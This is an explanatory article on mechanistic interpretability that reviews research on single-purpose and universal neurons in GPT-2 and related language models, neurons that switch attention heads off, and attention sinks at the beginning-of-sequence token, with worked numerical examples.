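# Single-purpose neurons in language models: what they do in circuits and how common they are

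## What a neuron, an attention head and a single meaning are

A single-purpose neuron is a unit inside a trained neural network that responds to one recognisable thing or does one recognisable job. In a language model, such a neuron might become active only on names of places in Canada, or might only lower the chance that the next word is a year. The search for these neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires such work to engage with a model's internal parts and to support claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. How common single-purpose neurons are matters because researchers could explain a model neuron by neuron if most neurons had one purpose each, but would need some other unit of explanation if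 few did.

Much of the discussion goes back to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which compared copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Between 1 and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies, and these recurring neurons usually had clear interpretations. The researchers separately examined the model's weights and found neurons with specific functions, such as switching off another component, but they did not show that most of the recurring neurons have such functions.

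### One token through a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It makes this prediction at the position of the last token, which is "October" in the example text "The meeting is on October".

The model first turns "October" into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT2-medium, which encodes the token and its place in the text. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT2-medium has 24 layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each component computes its output from a rescaled copy of the stream and adds that output to the stream, so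 the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the starting vector and all the components' outputs. Researchers can therefore isolate one neuron's contribution and subtract it.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At "October" the head multiplies the stream by a learned matrix to get a query vector. At "October" and every earlier position it uses a second matrix to get a key vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions and writes the result back through a fourth matrix:

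output of the head = W_O × Σ (proportion for position s × value at position s)

A head might put 0.7 of its attention on "meeting" and so bring information about the subject of the sentence to the current position. The proportions sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. Heads often place most of their attention on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a fixed marker in front of the text, and some neurons effectively turn a head off by directing its attention there.

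The MLP works only on the vector at "October" and moves no information between positions. GPT2-medium has 4,096 MLP neurons per layer, or 98,304 in total.

After the last layer, a final LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which brings every vector to about the same size. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which contains one learned vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, adding 1 to the logit of every token in a group multiplies the group's odds against all other tokens by e, about 2.7.

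### What one neuron computes

A neuron, in this literature, is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Two lines describe it completely:

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w_out

Here x is the rescaled residual stream at the current position, w_in is a vector of 1,024 learned input weights, b is the learned bias, a single number, and w_out is a vector of 1,024 learned output weights. The dot product w_in · x is large when the stream points in the direction of w_in. The function σ is a soft threshold. In GPT-2 it is the GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so an input of 3 gives almost exactly 3 and an input of −2 gives about −0.05. A neuron with a strongly negative bias therefore stays close to zero on most tokens. It "fires", meaning that its activation becomes large and positive, only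 when x matches w_in well enough to overcome the bias.

So w_in and b determine what the neuron responds to, and w_out determines the direction in which it pushes the stream. The architecture doesn't require these to be related. The activation sets only how far the neuron pushes, so a neuron that fires on two unrelated things pushes the stream in the same direction for both.

In newer models such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the two results together. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the neuron can respond to one thing with positive activations and another with negative ones. The division between input weights and output weights is the same as in older models.

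### One meaning or several

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The best-known polysemantic neuron was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes it among the early examples that shaped the field.

The word "seem" in that definition matters because the number of concepts a neuron responds to depends partly on who counts them. To someone who had never studied thermodynamics, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would seem to respond to unrelated things, since its activation would rise both with temperature and when two gases mix. In a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's blog post on the essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes treating a neuron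 with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because those meanings are probably similar within the network. Another researcher could record the same neuron as polysemantic.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. A monosemantic neuron is one whose axis lines up with a single feature. A feature can also lie at an angle to the axes, so that many neurons each represent part of it.

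Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If this is right, at least some neurons must respond to several features, which would explain polysemantic neurons. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one proposed cause of it. A network with fewer features than neurons would also have polysemantic neurons if its features' directions didn't line up with individual neurons.

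Doubts about single neurons led many researchers to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says that SAEs find features that can be easier to interpret than individual neurons. The drawback is that researchers then study the network through a second model. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Its parts can be neurons, attention heads or SAE features, and the smallest circuits in GPT-2 have only two parts, one neuron and the one head it affects.

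### Three questions about the same neuron

The claim that a neuron "does one thing" can be about what makes it fire, what its firing changes downstream, or whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

A hypothetical neuron shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose it is in a late layer and has a bias of −4. On names of months, w_in · x is 7, so the activation is about 3. On other tokens, the product is around 2 and the activation is about −0.05. Each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logits of all number tokens and does not change the logits of other tokens. After "October", the neuron therefore adds 1.2 to the logit of every number, which multiplies the odds of a number by about 3.3.

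The neuron could be called a month neuron, for what makes it fire, or a number neuron, for its effect. If the model gave a 99% probability to a number coming next, deleting the neuron lowers that to about 97%, so by this test the neuron looks dispensable. But if three other neurons have the same effect to the same degree, deleting all four lowers the probability from 99% to about 45%, assuming that the later layers do not react to the change.

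The disagreement is sharper if the neuron fires on "Psalm" and "Highway" as well as on months. Judged by the words it fires on, the neuron is now polysemantic, but it still has a single effect, since all these words tend to come before a number. A researcher who noticed this could redescribe the firing as "a number is about to come" and count the neuron as monosemantic after all. Cammarata reports a similar real case. A neuron that fires on the *Titanic* also appeared to fire on unrelated text, but "boat" was often the next word there. The tool that produced the descriptions had used only the text before each token.

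Each question also has its own methods, and some give stronger evidence than others. To learn what makes a neuron fire, researchers run a lot of text through the model, record the activations and look for a description that fits them. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations over 100 million tokens and compared them with the results of several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contained a digit or was all in capitals. This method finds correlations, and even a very strong correlation may not show what the neuron is for.

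A neuron's weights can give evidence about its downstream effects. Multiplying w_out by the unembedding matrix estimates how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each vocabulary token's logit. The estimate leaves out whatever later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is most useful near the end of the network. Gurnee and colleagues compare the neurons they understood this way to an animal's motor neurons, which are better described by the action they produce than by what they sense. Path ablation tests a neuron's effect on one later component by removing the neuron's contribution from that component's input only. Gurnee and colleagues used it to remove a neuron's contribution from a single attention head's input, then measured how the head's attention and the size of its output changed. This establishes cause and effect, but only for that one connection.

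Researchers use ordinary ablation to test whether behaviour depends on the neuron. They remove its contribution everywhere, by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and see how the prediction changes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) divides this into two tests, applied to groups of neurons. A group is necessary if removing it substantially changes the next-token probabilities. It is sufficient if removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves those probabilities about the same.

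They found a real counterpart to the four invented number neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons in six different layers raise the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The model's top choice had an average probability of 0.57, and removing all six neurons shifted that probability by 0.42 on average. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

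If deleting one neuron has no visible effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron does nothing. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about neurons in GPT-2 that respond to the previous token, where they suspect that the model has several redundant routes to the same information. Barez and colleagues point out that even when an intervention does change a behaviour, this establishes much less than showing precisely which mechanism produces it.

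Researchers hold three views of how much single neurons can explain. Gurnee and colleagues take the small share of recurring neurons as further evidence that the individual neuron is the wrong unit for most of what a network does. On this view, neurons with a clear purpose are exceptions. Based on a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata holds that most neurons have one main job, often with small related offshoots. The third view is that neurons work in small groups. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of candidate groups that recur across texts, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

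## Neurons that recur across separately trained models

Finding single-purpose neurons by inspection alone would require looking through tens of thousands of neurons and guessing what each one responds to. Gurnee and colleagues narrowed the search to universal neurons, which have close counterparts in other models trained from different random seeds. They expected these neurons to be single-purpose, or monosemantic.

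In earlier experiments with very small networks, the features that mattered most for performance tended to get their own neurons. The same features should matter in all models trained on the same text, so each model should have neurons dedicated to those features.

The second reason is that a neuron with one feature is more likely to recur by chance than a neuron with several. Suppose a model has 10,000 features and 100,000 neurons, and training assigns features to neurons at random. A neuron with one feature will almost certainly have a counterpart in a second such model. But there are about 167 billion ways to choose three features out of 10,000, so a neuron with three features has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a counterpart with the same three. This argument depends on random assignment. If training tends to put related features in the same neuron, as Cammarata suspects, a neuron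 with several meanings could recur too.

### How the experiment compares neurons

The models were five replications of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, labelled a to e within each size. Models of the same size share an architecture and training text and differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues chose these conditions because they favour recurrence. Models that differ in more than the seed would presumably have less in common.

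The position of a neuron within its layer is arbitrary, so neuron 500 in one model has no special relation to neuron 500 in another. The researchers therefore had to search for counterparts. They ran each model on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in stretches of 512 tokens, and used every neuron's activation at every token except padding, new lines and the BOS token. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each neuron i in model a and each neuron j in another model:

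ρ(i, j) = average of (v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j) / (σ_i × σ_j)

Here v_i is the activation of neuron i at one token, μ_i is its average over all tokens and σ_i is its standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

For one pair of GPT2-medium models, this requires about 9.7 billion correlations. Storing all the activations of two models would take about 39 terabytes at two bytes per number. (The paper gives 36 petabytes, apparently a mistake for terabytes.) The researchers avoided this by keeping only running totals, such as the sum of the products v_i × v_j, and calculating every correlation from them at the end.

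For each neuron in model a, they kept the highest correlation with any neuron in model b, and did the same for models c, d and e. A high correlation alone is not good evidence of a counterpart, because some of the 98,304 candidates will match fairly well by chance. Two layers can also contain the same information without having the same neurons, just as two maps of a town can show the same streets with their grid lines at different angles.

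As a baseline, the researchers multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a matrix of random numbers, which approximates a random rotation of activation space. Each resulting unit is a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The mixtures keep the layer's information but no longer line up with its individual neurons. If a neuron in model a matches some mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, the match with the real neuron is not evidence that an individual neuron recurs across the models.

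The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the four other models:

excess(i) = ¼ × Σ over models b to e of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures)

A hypothetical neuron has best matches of 0.84, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.74 in the four other models, which average 0.79. Its best matches among the mixtures are 0.23, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20, which average 0.21. Its excess is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, so this one is universal. If its best matches among the mixtures averaged 0.45 instead, its excess would be 0.34 and it would not be universal.

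Because the score is an average, a neuron could qualify as universal without having a counterpart in every model. For example, matches of 0.95 in three models and 0.25 in the fourth, with a baseline of 0.21, give an excess of about 0.57. Such cases must be a small minority, because a universal neuron's best match in the closest model is on average only 0.105 higher than its best match in the least close one.

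### How many neurons recur

The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, part of a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI. The table's counts for GPT2-small and Pythia-160M are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | MLP neurons | Training text | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | OpenWebText | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | OpenWebText | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
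| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | the Pile | about 460 | 1.26% |

Both the January 2024 preprint and the June 2024 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* give 1.23% for GPT2-medium, but 1,253 divided by 98,304 is 1.27%.

Size alone cannot explain the differences, because GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, yet the share that recur is more than three times as high in GPT2-small. The gap between the two GPT-2 sizes may also come partly from the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the best match among random mixtures may rise faster with model size than the best match among real neurons. This would lower the excess in the larger model even if its neurons recurred just as often.

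The 0.5 threshold is a convention, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the measure to five GPT2-small models three quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. Their 5.71% is not directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because they scored each pair of models separately, so a neuron needed a counterpart in only one other model.

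Nandan and colleagues also used only 5 million tokens. The amount of text can affect which neurons match. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons between two larger models from different families, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and found that the set of matched neurons became more stable as the text grew from a thousand tokens to 100 million. It used 10 million as a practical compromise. Gurnee and colleagues used more than enough text by that standard.

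The 95 to 99% of neurons that aren't universal may still be clear. For example, one training run might produce a neuron for legal text, while another spreads the same feature over several neurons. The legal neuron would fail the universality test even though its function is clear. In the preprint, Gurnee and colleagues remarked that individual neurons are the wrong unit of explanation. They dropped this remark from the published version and concluded only that about 1 to 5% of neurons pass "a certain threshold of universality".

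### What sets universal neurons apart

Universal neurons differ from other neurons in the same layer in several ways that can be measured without interpreting what the neurons mean. They tend to have large input and output weights. Training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, so a neuron keeps large weights only if they improve the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that universal neurons are important, and Nandan and colleagues later found that removing all of them changes the model's predictions much more than removing all the other neurons.

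Universal neurons also tend to have strongly negative biases, so they are inactive on most tokens. They differ most clearly from other neurons in the distribution of their pre-activation, the value of w_in · x + b before the GELU. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Non-universal neurons are usually close to these values, while universal neurons have much higher skew and kurtosis.

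One would expect this from a neuron that detects one uncommon thing. If its pre-activation is −2 on 99% of tokens and 5 on the remaining 1%, the skew is about 9.8 and the kurtosis about 98. If a neuron's input is instead the sum of many small, unrelated influences, the distribution of its pre-activations will be close to a bell curve.

High skew and kurtosis show that a neuron fires rarely and strongly, but they don't prove that it fires on only one thing. If the neuron reached 5 on three unrelated things, each on 1% of tokens, the skew would still be about 5.5 and the kurtosis about 31.

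Other neurons, at the opposite extreme, are active on most tokens. Almost all of these have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and most are in the first quarter of the network. Few are universal. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they do not fully understand.

### The families of universal neurons

To learn what universal neurons respond to, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote their several hundred automatic tests. Each test assigns a yes or no to every token. The researchers scored a test by how much of the variation in a neuron's activation it accounts for:

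variance reduction = 1 − [(1 − β) × σ²(v | no) + β × σ²(v | yes)] / σ²(v)

Here β is the fraction of tokens with the answer "yes", σ²(v) is the variance of the neuron's activation over all tokens, and the other two terms are its variance within the "no" tokens and within the "yes" tokens. The score is 1 if the answer determines the activation exactly, since both of those variances are then zero, and about 0 if the answer doesn't help predict the activation. Regression trees, a common statistical method, use the same quantity to decide how to split data.

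Suppose 1% of tokens contain a digit. A neuron's activation averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on those tokens, and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 on all others. The neuron then scores 0.88 on the digit test. If it also fired just as strongly on an unrelated 1% of tokens, the score would drop to 0.46. The measure is therefore sensitive to a second meaning if that meaning is common enough to contribute much of the variance.

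The most common family consists of unigram neurons, which fire almost exactly when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. Most are in the first two layers. They are a little surprising, because the vector that enters the first layer already identifies the token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses these neurons to add information about the token that doesn't fit in that vector. A common word such as "on" has four tokens, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front, and "on" neurons can differ in how they respond to these variants. Some unigram neurons distinguish the word "an" from the "an" at the start of "anagram".

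Each alphabet neuron fires most strongly on the token for a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with that letter. The researchers found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

Other neurons respond to the previous token. After noticing a neuron that fired almost only when the previous token contained a comma, the researchers reran the unigram tests with every label shifted forward one position and found many more. These previous-token neurons are most common in layers 4 to 6. They depend on an attention head in the same or an earlier layer to copy information about the previous token to the current position.

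Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, regardless of which token it is. Gurnee and colleagues looked for them using the approach of *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024), which had reported such neurons in Meta's OPT models. The method measures the mutual information between activation and position, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Unlike a correlation, it can detect a neuron that is active only between, say, the 50th and 100th tokens. In the GPT-2 models, position neurons are concentrated in the first three layers. They too seem redundant at first, since the starting vector already encodes the position.

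To find syntax neurons, the researchers labelled the text with spaCy, a program that identifies parts of speech and grammatical relations. They found neurons for negation, plurals and particular verb forms throughout the network.

The last family, semantic neurons, responds to topics and kinds of text. Three examples fire most strongly on places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Another is active in medical writing, such as abstracts from the PubMed database, and many always fire on non-English text. No simple rule can label every token by topic, so the researchers relied on the Pile's source labels and on topics they named by hand after a statistical program grouped the text. They expected this approach to miss many interpretable neurons.

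### How good the evidence for clear meanings is

The claim that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations is based on this combination of manual inspection and automatic labels. It is quite well supported for unigram neurons, since anyone can check whether a neuron fires on a given token and nothing else. The support is weaker for semantic neurons, because defining a topic and deciding whether a neuron matches it both take more judgement.

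The researchers also developed their tests after looking at the universal neurons, so the labels were likely to fit those neurons. They did not have the descriptions judged by raters who didn't know which neurons were universal. They also did not report how many of the 1,253 neurons the families cover, or how many non-universal neurons would do well on the same tests. "Usually" is therefore an informed impression rather than a measured rate. The experiment gives good evidence that many universal neurons are clear, but much less evidence that they are clearer than other neurons.

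*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gave each neuron an automated interpretability score, intended to measure how selective and consistent its responses are, and recorded its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of four image models and, more weakly, across GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, which differ in far more than their random seeds.

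This supports the idea that recurrence and clarity go together, without relying on researchers' impressions of individual neurons. However, the language test used the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia in isolation, which gives a neuron that depends on the previous token, the position or the topic nothing to respond to. The study also used raw correlations without subtracting a rotated baseline. Finally, a weak positive relation is compatible with many clear neurons having no counterpart and many unclear ones having one.

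### Near-duplicates

Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to duplicate others in the same model. Several neurons may fire on the same word, and they counted 105 that respond to the BOS token. (The correlations left out BOS positions, so firing on BOS cannot have given any neuron a high score.) Such duplication looks wasteful, because one neuron with doubled output weights would have the same effect as two identical ones.

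They considered five explanations:

- **Weight decay.** The penalty applies to squared weights, so one output vector of length 2 costs 4 units, while two of length 1 cost 2 units between them. This favours spreading a computation out, although the second neuron also needs its own input weights.
- **Dropout.** This training technique sets random values to zero, which makes backups useful. But the GPT-2 models applied it to the output of the whole MLP layer and not to individual neurons, so it gives little reason to duplicate a neuron.
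- **Leftovers from earlier in training.** Some neurons may have been useful at an earlier stage and then stayed as they were because no small change to their weights would improve the model.
- **Different rare features.** The neurons may agree on a common feature while each also responds to other, rarer features of its own.
- **Ensembling.** Each neuron may detect the same feature with its own independent errors, so that their combined output is more accurate. With four equally noisy neurons, averaging halves the typical error.

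To choose between these explanations, the researchers compared the neurons' weights and found very few exact duplicates. They took this as evidence for different rare features and for ensembling, since under either explanation the neurons would be similar but not identical.

Universal neurons may differ in the rare features they respond to, which complicates the link between universality and monosemanticity. For example, two neurons in different models might both fire at strength 5 on the word "on", which makes up 1% of tokens. One also fires at strength 5 on chess notation and the other on recipes, each of which makes up 0.02% of tokens. The correlation between the neurons is still 0.98, because "on" accounts for nearly all the variation in both. Both would very probably count as universal, and "on" would also score about 0.98 for each neuron on the variance-reduction test, even though both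 neurons are polysemantic.

Duplicate neurons are also counted separately. Each neuron in model a gets its own best match, and several can share the same match, so if five near-identical neurons respond to one word, all five count as universal. There are therefore fewer distinct features with their own recurring neuron than there are universal neurons, though Gurnee and colleagues do not estimate how many fewer. GPT2-small has the most redundancy of this kind among the three models, and also the highest share of universal neurons.

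## Neurons that switch attention heads off

Gurnee and colleagues found from the weights that some neurons control attention heads. When one of these neurons fires, a head in a later layer moves its attention to the BOS token and adds much less to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues call these attention deactivation neurons.

### Why attention to the BOS token shrinks a head's output

Because a head's attention proportions sum to one, any attention that BOS gains comes from the other tokens. Suppose a head puts a share p of its attention on BOS. Its output then has two parts:

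output = p × W_O v_BOS + (1 − p) × (what the head would write without BOS)

Here W_O v_BOS is the BOS value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. As p rises, everything the head copies from the rest of the text shrinks by the same factor. If W_O v_BOS is also short, the whole output shrinks.

For example, suppose BOS has a score of 2 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. Exponentiating gives about 7.4 for BOS and 1 for each of the others, so BOS gets 7.4 / 17.4, or 42%, of the attention. A neuron then fires and adds 3 to the BOS score, raising it to 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, BOS now gets 94% of the attention, and each of the other tokens drops from 5.8% to 0.6%.

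The neuron hasn't changed the scores of the other tokens, so their shares stay in the same proportion. The head still copies the same mixture of information from the text, but at about a ninth of the strength.

Tokens in GPT-2 can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. BOS comes first, so W_O v_BOS is the same for every text and contains no information about the text. In GPT2-medium, the median head's W_O v_BOS is also 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

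Suppose that, for a head at this median, the mixture from the other ten tokens has length 1 and W_O v_BOS has length about 0.05. Before the neuron fires, the text part of the output has length 0.58 and the BOS part has length 0.02. Afterwards the lengths are 0.06 and 0.05. The head still writes a small output, almost half of which is the constant BOS vector.

Half of the heads have a ratio below 19.4, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report the lowest ratio. If a head's output for BOS were as long as its output for other tokens, moving attention to BOS would replace one output with another instead of turning the head off.

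The switching happens separately at each token. A neuron that fires at "October" changes only the query at "October", so the same head can be off there and fully on at the next token. In each layer, the MLP runs after the attention heads, so a neuron can affect only heads in later layers.

### Finding the neurons from the weights

A neuron with activation a adds a × w_out to the residual stream, and therefore a × W_Q w_out to the query of a head with query matrix W_Q. The BOS score is the dot product of the query with the BOS key, k_BOS, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query. A query in GPT2-medium has 64 entries, so the divisor is 8. Apart from the rescaling of the stream, the neuron changes the BOS score by

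a × (w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS) / 8

If the part in brackets is 8 and the activation is 3, the neuron adds the 3 points in the example above.

The part in brackets depends only on the trained weights and the constant BOS key. Researchers can therefore calculate it without collecting activations over a large body of text. Gurnee and colleagues first scaled each neuron's output vector to a length of 1, so that the result measures direction and not strength, and used this as a heuristic score:

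h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS

A positive h suggests that the neuron turns the head down by raising attention to BOS when it fires. A negative h suggests that the neuron is an attention activation neuron, which moves attention from BOS back to the text. These neurons influence which earlier token the head attends to only to the extent that their output also aligns with the keys of particular tokens.

GPT2-medium has about 18 million pairs of a neuron and a later head, so some pairs will score fairly high by chance. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the same score for random directions of length 1. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.03, and the largest in 18 million random pairs would be about 0.17. They compared the distributions of neuron scores and random scores for all heads and looked for neurons that stood out.

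The score h is only a first filter. It measures the neuron's effect on the BOS token's attention score alone, but the softmax depends on the differences between tokens' attention scores. A neuron that added 3 to every token's attention score would have a high h without changing the head's attention. The score h also doesn't account for how often or how strongly the neuron fires.

### Removing one neuron from one head's input

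Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested their best candidates by path ablation. Their main example is the pair of neuron 3594 in layer 4 and head 0 in layer 5, counting from zero. This neuron has the highest score for that head of any neuron in layer 4.

They compared a normal run of the model with one in which they deleted the neuron's contribution to the head's input at the current token only. In both runs, they measured how much attention the head gave to BOS and the length of its output vector.

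They repeated this for a random sample of tokens from the second half of each text. Near the beginning of a text, a head can attend to only a few tokens and may attend heavily to BOS for that reason alone. At the second position, it can attend only to BOS and the current token.

When the neuron was active, deleting its contribution lowered the head's attention to BOS and made the head's output vector longer. In the normal run, BOS received more attention when the neuron's activation was stronger. These results match what the arithmetic predicts and show that the neuron turns the head down. The researchers published the results as plots and did not give an average effect size.

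The paper also shows five other neuron-head pairs, which include both activation and deactivation neurons. Three of them pair head 8 in layer 15 with different neurons from layer 14. The other two involve one head in layer 20 and one in layer 22. Counting the earlier pair, the neuron is in the layer just before the head in five of the six pairs, and two layers before it in the sixth.

Six neurons and four heads are a small part of a model with 98,304 neurons and 384 heads. The researchers also picked at least the main example for its high score, so we can't tell from these six pairs how common this kind of control is. A head could have no such neuron, or many weak ones whose effects add up. Three of the six neurons act on the same head, which suggests that neurons sometimes share control of a head.

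The experiment also doesn't show what makes these neurons fire in ordinary text. For example, it doesn't show whether neuron 3594 fires when the head's information would be misleading or when it would be redundant. Gurnee and colleagues don't describe what the head does either, so it is hard to explain why turning it off at a particular token would help.

They also didn't measure the effect on the next-token prediction, only on the head's output. A large change in that output could make little difference to the final probabilities if other components provide the same information.

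The paper also doesn't report an excess correlation for any of the six neurons. Its conclusion mentions control of attention heads as a role of some universal neurons, but the published results don't show how many head-controlling neurons recur across training runs.

### How GPT-2 comes to attend to BOS

Calling these neurons switches also assumes that a head is off when it attends to BOS. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, drawing on research into attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

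*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues, who found heads in which every token attended to the first one and used this to let existing models generate long texts without further training. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, the sink at BOS receives almost 80% of attention, a figure that *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) quotes from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025).

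*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that even small models learn to form attention sinks, but only after effective training on enough data. It describes a sink as a store for extra attention that may contribute nothing to the head's output.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how the smallest GPT-2 model produces its sink. GPT-2 computes each query by multiplying the stream by W_Q and adding a learned constant called the query bias. The dot product of this bias with a key raises or lowers that key's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. The increase is unusually large for the first position.

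The increase is large because the first MLP layer turns the encoding of position 1 into a vector with very large values, called massive activations, at three of its 768 coordinates. In most later heads, the query bias and key matrix are especially sensitive to these three coordinates, so the first position gets a high attention score.

To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one component at a time and measured the average attention to the first position across all heads in eight of the twelve layers. They used 300 passages of 40 tokens, taken from ordinary English, mathematics problems and computer code.

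| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| No change | 56.3% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 1.7% |
| Set the BOS token's own embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Skip all MLP layers | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

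In this model, the first position becomes a sink because of where it is. The identity of the BOS token makes almost no difference.

The query bias favours BOS at every token, so many heads attend mostly to BOS by default. A deactivation neuron strengthens this existing preference, as in the example where BOS started with a score of 2. An activation neuron, or any other component that raises the scores of ordinary tokens, has to overcome that preference. In a model like this, we need to explain what turns a head on as much as what turns it off.

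Some neurons may help create the attention sink. Any first-layer neurons among the 105 that respond to BOS are natural candidates for producing the massive activations, but neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this for individual neurons.

The details differ in other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without MLP layers or without position encodings. They explain how GPT-2 builds its sink but make no claim about why the sink is useful.

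### Evidence that attending to BOS means "off"

If heads attend to a sink when their function doesn't apply to the current token, then even important heads should attend to it often. Induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, fit this prediction. When a text repeats the name "Ada Lovelace", an induction head can attend from the second "Ada" to the first "Lovelace" and raise the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Most tokens aren't part of such a repetition, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small each give BOS more than 60% of their attention on average.

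The same study turned these heads off by forcing all their attention onto the first token. Turning off one of them significantly reduced the average activation of a neuron in the last layer that helps set how confident the model's prediction is. In this experiment, the head was turned off by the experimenters, not by a neuron.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under conditions they check in trained models, a head writes exactly zero at a token if and only if that token attends only to BOS. Real heads only approximate this. In their measurements, a head counts as a sink if BOS gets at least 40% of its attention, but such a head can still write more than half of what it would without BOS, as in the example with 42%.

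The best evidence comes from models that have another way to turn a head off. If heads use BOS only because their attention must sum to one, removing that constraint should remove the sink. Some models use a sigmoid function to give each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found no sinks in such models with up to a billion parameters.

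According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), Miller proposed another option in 2023, which is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax. This has the same effect as an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If ten tokens each have a score of −5, an ordinary softmax still gives each of them 10% of the attention. With the added 1, they get 6% in total and the rest goes to no token. The ten tokens also got 6% when BOS scored 5 points more than they did. Because its value vector is short, BOS approximates the added 1.

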